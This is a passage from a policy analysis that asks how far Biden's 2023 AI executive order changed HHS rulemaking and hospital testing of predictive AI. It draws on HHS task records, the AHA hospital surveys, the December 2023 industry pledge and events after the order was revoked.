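| Consider action on discrimination | 27 April 2024 | Released a rule on 26 April | Done |
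| AI safety programme | 29 October 2024 | Reported it established, then asked for ideas | Partly done |
| Drug development strategy | 29 October 2024 | Reported objectives and principles | Apparently never published separately |
| Plan on algorithms in benefits | 27 April 2024 | Published it on 29 April | Done, two days late |
| Grants for responsible AI | None | Not clear from public records | Cannot be judged |

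The two-day delay hardly matters, because 27 April was a Saturday. It is less clear whether the strategic plan was late. Stanford's tracker records that an HHS official told a House committee on 19 December 2023 that the department had launched the task force. If the task force's year to produce the plan had begun by then, the plan was due by 18 December 2024 and came about three weeks late. Micky Tripathi, HHS's acting chief AI officer, had already said at a conference on 8 October that the department expected to publish it in January, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Updating AI Strategic Plan, Release Set for January*.

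The White House was generous in describing progress on the last two dated tasks. On 30 October 2024 it announced that HHS had established a safety programme to track harmful incidents. The next day, AHRQ published a notice in the Federal Register of a meeting to discuss how to implement the instruction to establish one. For drug development, the White House credited HHS with "objectives, goals, and high-level principles", which were only part of the strategy Biden had asked for. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) nevertheless listed the strategy as developed.

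HHS visibly finished four of its eight tasks. Those four did not include the assurance strategy or the error register, which could have helped hospitals most in judging whether their AI worked.

Completing the order's tasks did little to protect it. In July 2024, Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) predicted that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had completed most of its tasks, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

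### Rules already under way

| Instrument | Proposal or draft | Final version | Timing of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage limits on refusals | December 2022 | April 2023 | Six months before the order |
| HTI-1, with the model cards | April 2023 | December 2023 | Six weeks after |
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools | August 2022 | April 2024 | Six months after |
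| FDA guidance on planned device updates | April 2023 | December 2024 | 13 months after |

CMS finished the Medicare Advantage rule before Biden signed the order, so that rule does not meet the first premise. The others meet it, but only because they are dated by their final versions.

The White House included HTI-1 and the Section 1557 rule among the achievements of the order's first year. *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation*, a law firm's guide, goes further and lists the transparency rule among the actions HHS took "in compliance with" the order. But Biden's advisers Brainard, Tanden and Prabhakar (2023) wrote in *Delivering on the Promise of AI to Improve Health Outcomes* that the order's health tasks built on "important work already underway at HHS", and gave the transparency rule as an example.

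Still, agencies do not always finalize the rules they propose. CMS later proposed AI provisions for Medicare Advantage and then dropped them. The order might have helped HTI-1 or the Section 1557 rule survive, arrive sooner or become stricter.

### Speed, coordination and political cover

The order had little time to speed up HTI-1. ONC's final text fills more than 200 pages of the Federal Register and responds to public comments on the proposal. Officials must have written most of it before the order was signed on 30 October 2023.

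The order is more likely to have sped up the Section 1557 rule, which HHS released one day before the order's deadline for its task on discrimination. But agencies across the government were hurrying that spring anyway, to prevent the next Congress from overturning their rules under the Congressional Review Act. The AI provision was also a small part of a long rule that covered interpreters, insurance and much else, so the order would have had to speed up the whole rule.

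The order may have affected what the rule required, since OCR added the duties to identify risky tools and reduce the risk only after the 2022 proposal. The public comments could help test this, because the comment period closed a year before the order. If many people had already asked for such duties in 2022, OCR may have added them even without the order. Dated drafts would be stronger evidence. The order would be a likely cause if the duties first appeared in a draft from November 2023, but it could not be the cause if they were already in a draft from that summer. Agencies can usually keep such drafts private, so the answer may have to come from the officials who wrote them.

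The evidence of coordination is firmer. Biden's order led to OMB memorandum M-24-10, which required departments to set up AI governance bodies. HHS (2025) reported in its compliance plan that its AI Governance Board, led by the Deputy Secretary, first met in May 2024, and that staff had begun checking AI policies across the department against the order and the memorandum. This meets the first two premises. It is less clear whether this coordination helped anyone outside the department. In June 2026, respondents to HHS's request for information were still asking for its agencies to stop taking conflicting approaches.

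Political cover would be the hardest of the three to detect. An ONC official facing complaints from software vendors could cite the president's instruction and refuse to weaken the rule. ONC did describe its rule as aligned with the order, but agencies routinely cite the president's priorities. Better evidence would be a provision that vendors or White House reviewers tried to remove and officials kept by invoking the order. No such case seems to be public.

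### What hospitals reported

The best figures on practice come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey, which HHS funds. It covers nonfederal general, children's and cancer hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares two rounds of the survey. Hospitals answered the first between March and August 2023, just before the order, and the second between April and September 2024.

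| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI in their record system | 66% | 71% |
| *Among those hospitals:* | | |
| Checked at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored or re-evaluated at least some models in use | Not asked | 79% |

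The figures on use come from 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024. Of these, 1,696 in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024 had predictive AI and answered questions about their testing.

The share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed, but those that tested did so more thoroughly. Partly because more hospitals were using AI, the share of all hospitals that checked most of their models for bias rose from about 29 to 40 per cent. Chang and colleagues found that the increases in thorough testing were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

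These changes came after the order but before the main new duties took effect. Vendors did not have to supply model cards until the end of 2024, and hospitals had until May 2025 to look for discriminatory tools. Hospitals may have been preparing for those deadlines, responding to the order, or doing what they would have done anyway.

The survey cannot separate these explanations, because Biden's order applied to the whole country at once and left out no group of American hospitals. Under the order, M-24-10 required federal hospitals, but not private ones, to change their practice. Federal hospitals would therefore make a useful comparison, but the survey excludes them.

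AI was also spreading quickly for reasons unrelated to the order. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 per cent in a year, and for scheduling from 51 to 67 per cent. In the same 2024 survey, 31.5 per cent of hospitals already had generative AI in their record systems, and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A hospital buying many new tools has good reason to set up a testing process even without the order.

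The rush of purchases also makes the measure harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital has four untested clinical models, then buys six billing and scheduling models and tests each one. It can now report that it tests most of its models, although it still hasn't tested any of the clinical ones.

The answers are self-reported, usually by the person who knows most about the hospital's technology. Hospitals may differ in what they count as an accuracy check, from a study of thousands of their own patients to a look at the vendor's figures. In 2024, 15 per cent of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked accuracy, and 21 per cent did not know whether it checked for bias. Very few said it checked nothing. Publicity about AI safety may also have made people more willing to report testing, even if the testing itself had not changed. Only 58 per cent of hospitals responded in 2023 and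 51 per cent in 2024. The researchers weighted the results to compensate, but weighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure.

Hospitals' use of predictive AI varied far more with system membership and record vendor than with the year. In 2024, 86 per cent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37 per cent of independent hospitals. Use was 90 per cent among customers of the largest record vendor and 50 per cent among customers of other vendors. The gap between independent hospitals and those in systems was almost as wide as it had been before the order.

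In a 2024 survey, 66 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI reported a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and 74 per cent gave the job to more than one group. These figures are encouraging, but earlier surveys didn't include the question, so nobody can tell how many of the committees existed before Biden signed the order.

### The pledge of December 2023

Six weeks after the order, the White House announced that 28 health care providers and insurers had made voluntary commitments on AI. The signatories included Duke Health, Geisinger, Mass General Brigham, CVS Health and the insurer Premera Blue Cross. Healthcare Finance News called these "demand-side" commitments because they came from organisations that buy and use AI, whereas earlier pledges had come mainly from developers.

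The signatories accepted the FAVES principles, which HHS later used in its strategic plan. They also promised to tell users when content was largely AI-generated and nobody had reviewed or edited it. This promise did not require a hospital to mention that a chatbot had drafted a reply to a patient if a nurse read the reply before sending it. The signatories agreed to monitor applications built on foundation models and deal with any harm, and to develop uses that would widen access to care or reduce staff burnout.

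The Coalition for Health AI led and organised the pledge, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Healthcare Providers and AI Companies Commit to Safe AI Use*, although Brainard and colleagues presented it as a response to the administration's leadership. The coalition had been working on standards for health AI before the order. The White House had secured promises from leading AI companies in July 2023 without an executive order, and it could probably have obtained this pledge the same way, although the publicity around the order may have helped with recruitment.

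The pledge later grew to nearly 40 health systems and insurers, according to Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system that joined. No public account appears to exist of whether the members kept their promises. For some, it would now be hard to tell, since a notice from UC Davis Health today may result more from California's labelling law than from the pledge. Organisations that volunteer are also likely to be doing most of what they promise already.

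### After January 2025

Trump's revocation of the order is the closest thing to a natural experiment on its effect. If hospitals had been testing their AI largely because of the order, their efforts should have weakened afterward.

The 2024 survey appears to be the newest with published figures on testing, and it ended four months before the revocation. Even a 2025 survey would be hard to interpret, because two new requirements would have encouraged testing around the time the order ended. Model cards became compulsory three weeks before the revocation, and the discrimination duties just over three months after it. A further rise in testing could mean that the order had never mattered to hospitals, or that these requirements had taken its place.

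Private work on AI governance continued after the order was revoked. The Joint Commission followed its 2025 guidance with a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the certificate assesses whether a hospital has sound governance, monitoring and staff training, and does not judge individual AI products. This suggests that interest in governance did not depend on the order. But private bodies may have done more because the federal government was doing less, in which case the revocation had a different effect from the one its critics feared.

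Hospital executives pay attention to executive orders, even ones that place no duty on them. Several discussed Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws in Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump AI order prompts reassessment of strategy at health systems*. Darrell Bodnar, chief information officer of North Country Healthcare in New Hampshire, thought the order was shifting attention from compliance checklists toward clearer accountability within health systems. Discussing an order is very different from changing how a hospital tests a sepsis alert, but it shows how a White House order might influence hospitals it doesn't bind.

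### A signal, or very little?

One view is that the order mattered mainly as a signal. Firms prepare for rules they expect, so an announcement can change behaviour before any rule takes effect. Hogan Lovells told clients that the order might foreshadow government action, and suggested that they follow the task force's work and start building their own processes for assessing AI. Thorough testing grew during 2024, before most of the duties applied, as one would expect if hospitals took such advice.

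The order repeated warnings that were already coming from other sources. ONC and OCR had both published their proposals before it. The failure of Epic's first sepsis model had been public since 2021, and ChatGPT had led hospital boards to discuss AI by early 2023. The order may have had some additional effect, but none of the available figures isolates it.

The opposing view is that the order made little difference to health AI. The order placed no direct duty on private hospitals or their software suppliers, the important rules had their own statutes and timetables, and hospitals did not visibly change after it was revoked. This view fits the evidence on private hospitals better, but it would be wrong about federal hospitals, which had to meet the testing requirements in M-24-10. It also discounts the unfinished tasks too much, since fifteen months is a short time to build a national system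 for testing AI or recording its errors.

The Biden and Trump administrations both had reasons to present the order as powerful. Biden's officials wanted credit for the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Trump administration notice in February 2025 said the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI". Neither administration offered a comparison that could support its claim for health care.

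Researchers could still roughly test whether the order worked as a signal. The hospital association sells the survey data, and the names of the pledge's original 28 signatories are public. If the signal worked, hospitals that joined the pledge should have increased their testing more between 2023 and 2024 than hospitals of similar size, wealth and record vendor that did not join. A larger increase would not prove that the order caused it, because the signatories may already have been planning it. But if they changed no more than the others, it would be hard to argue that the signal had influenced anyone.
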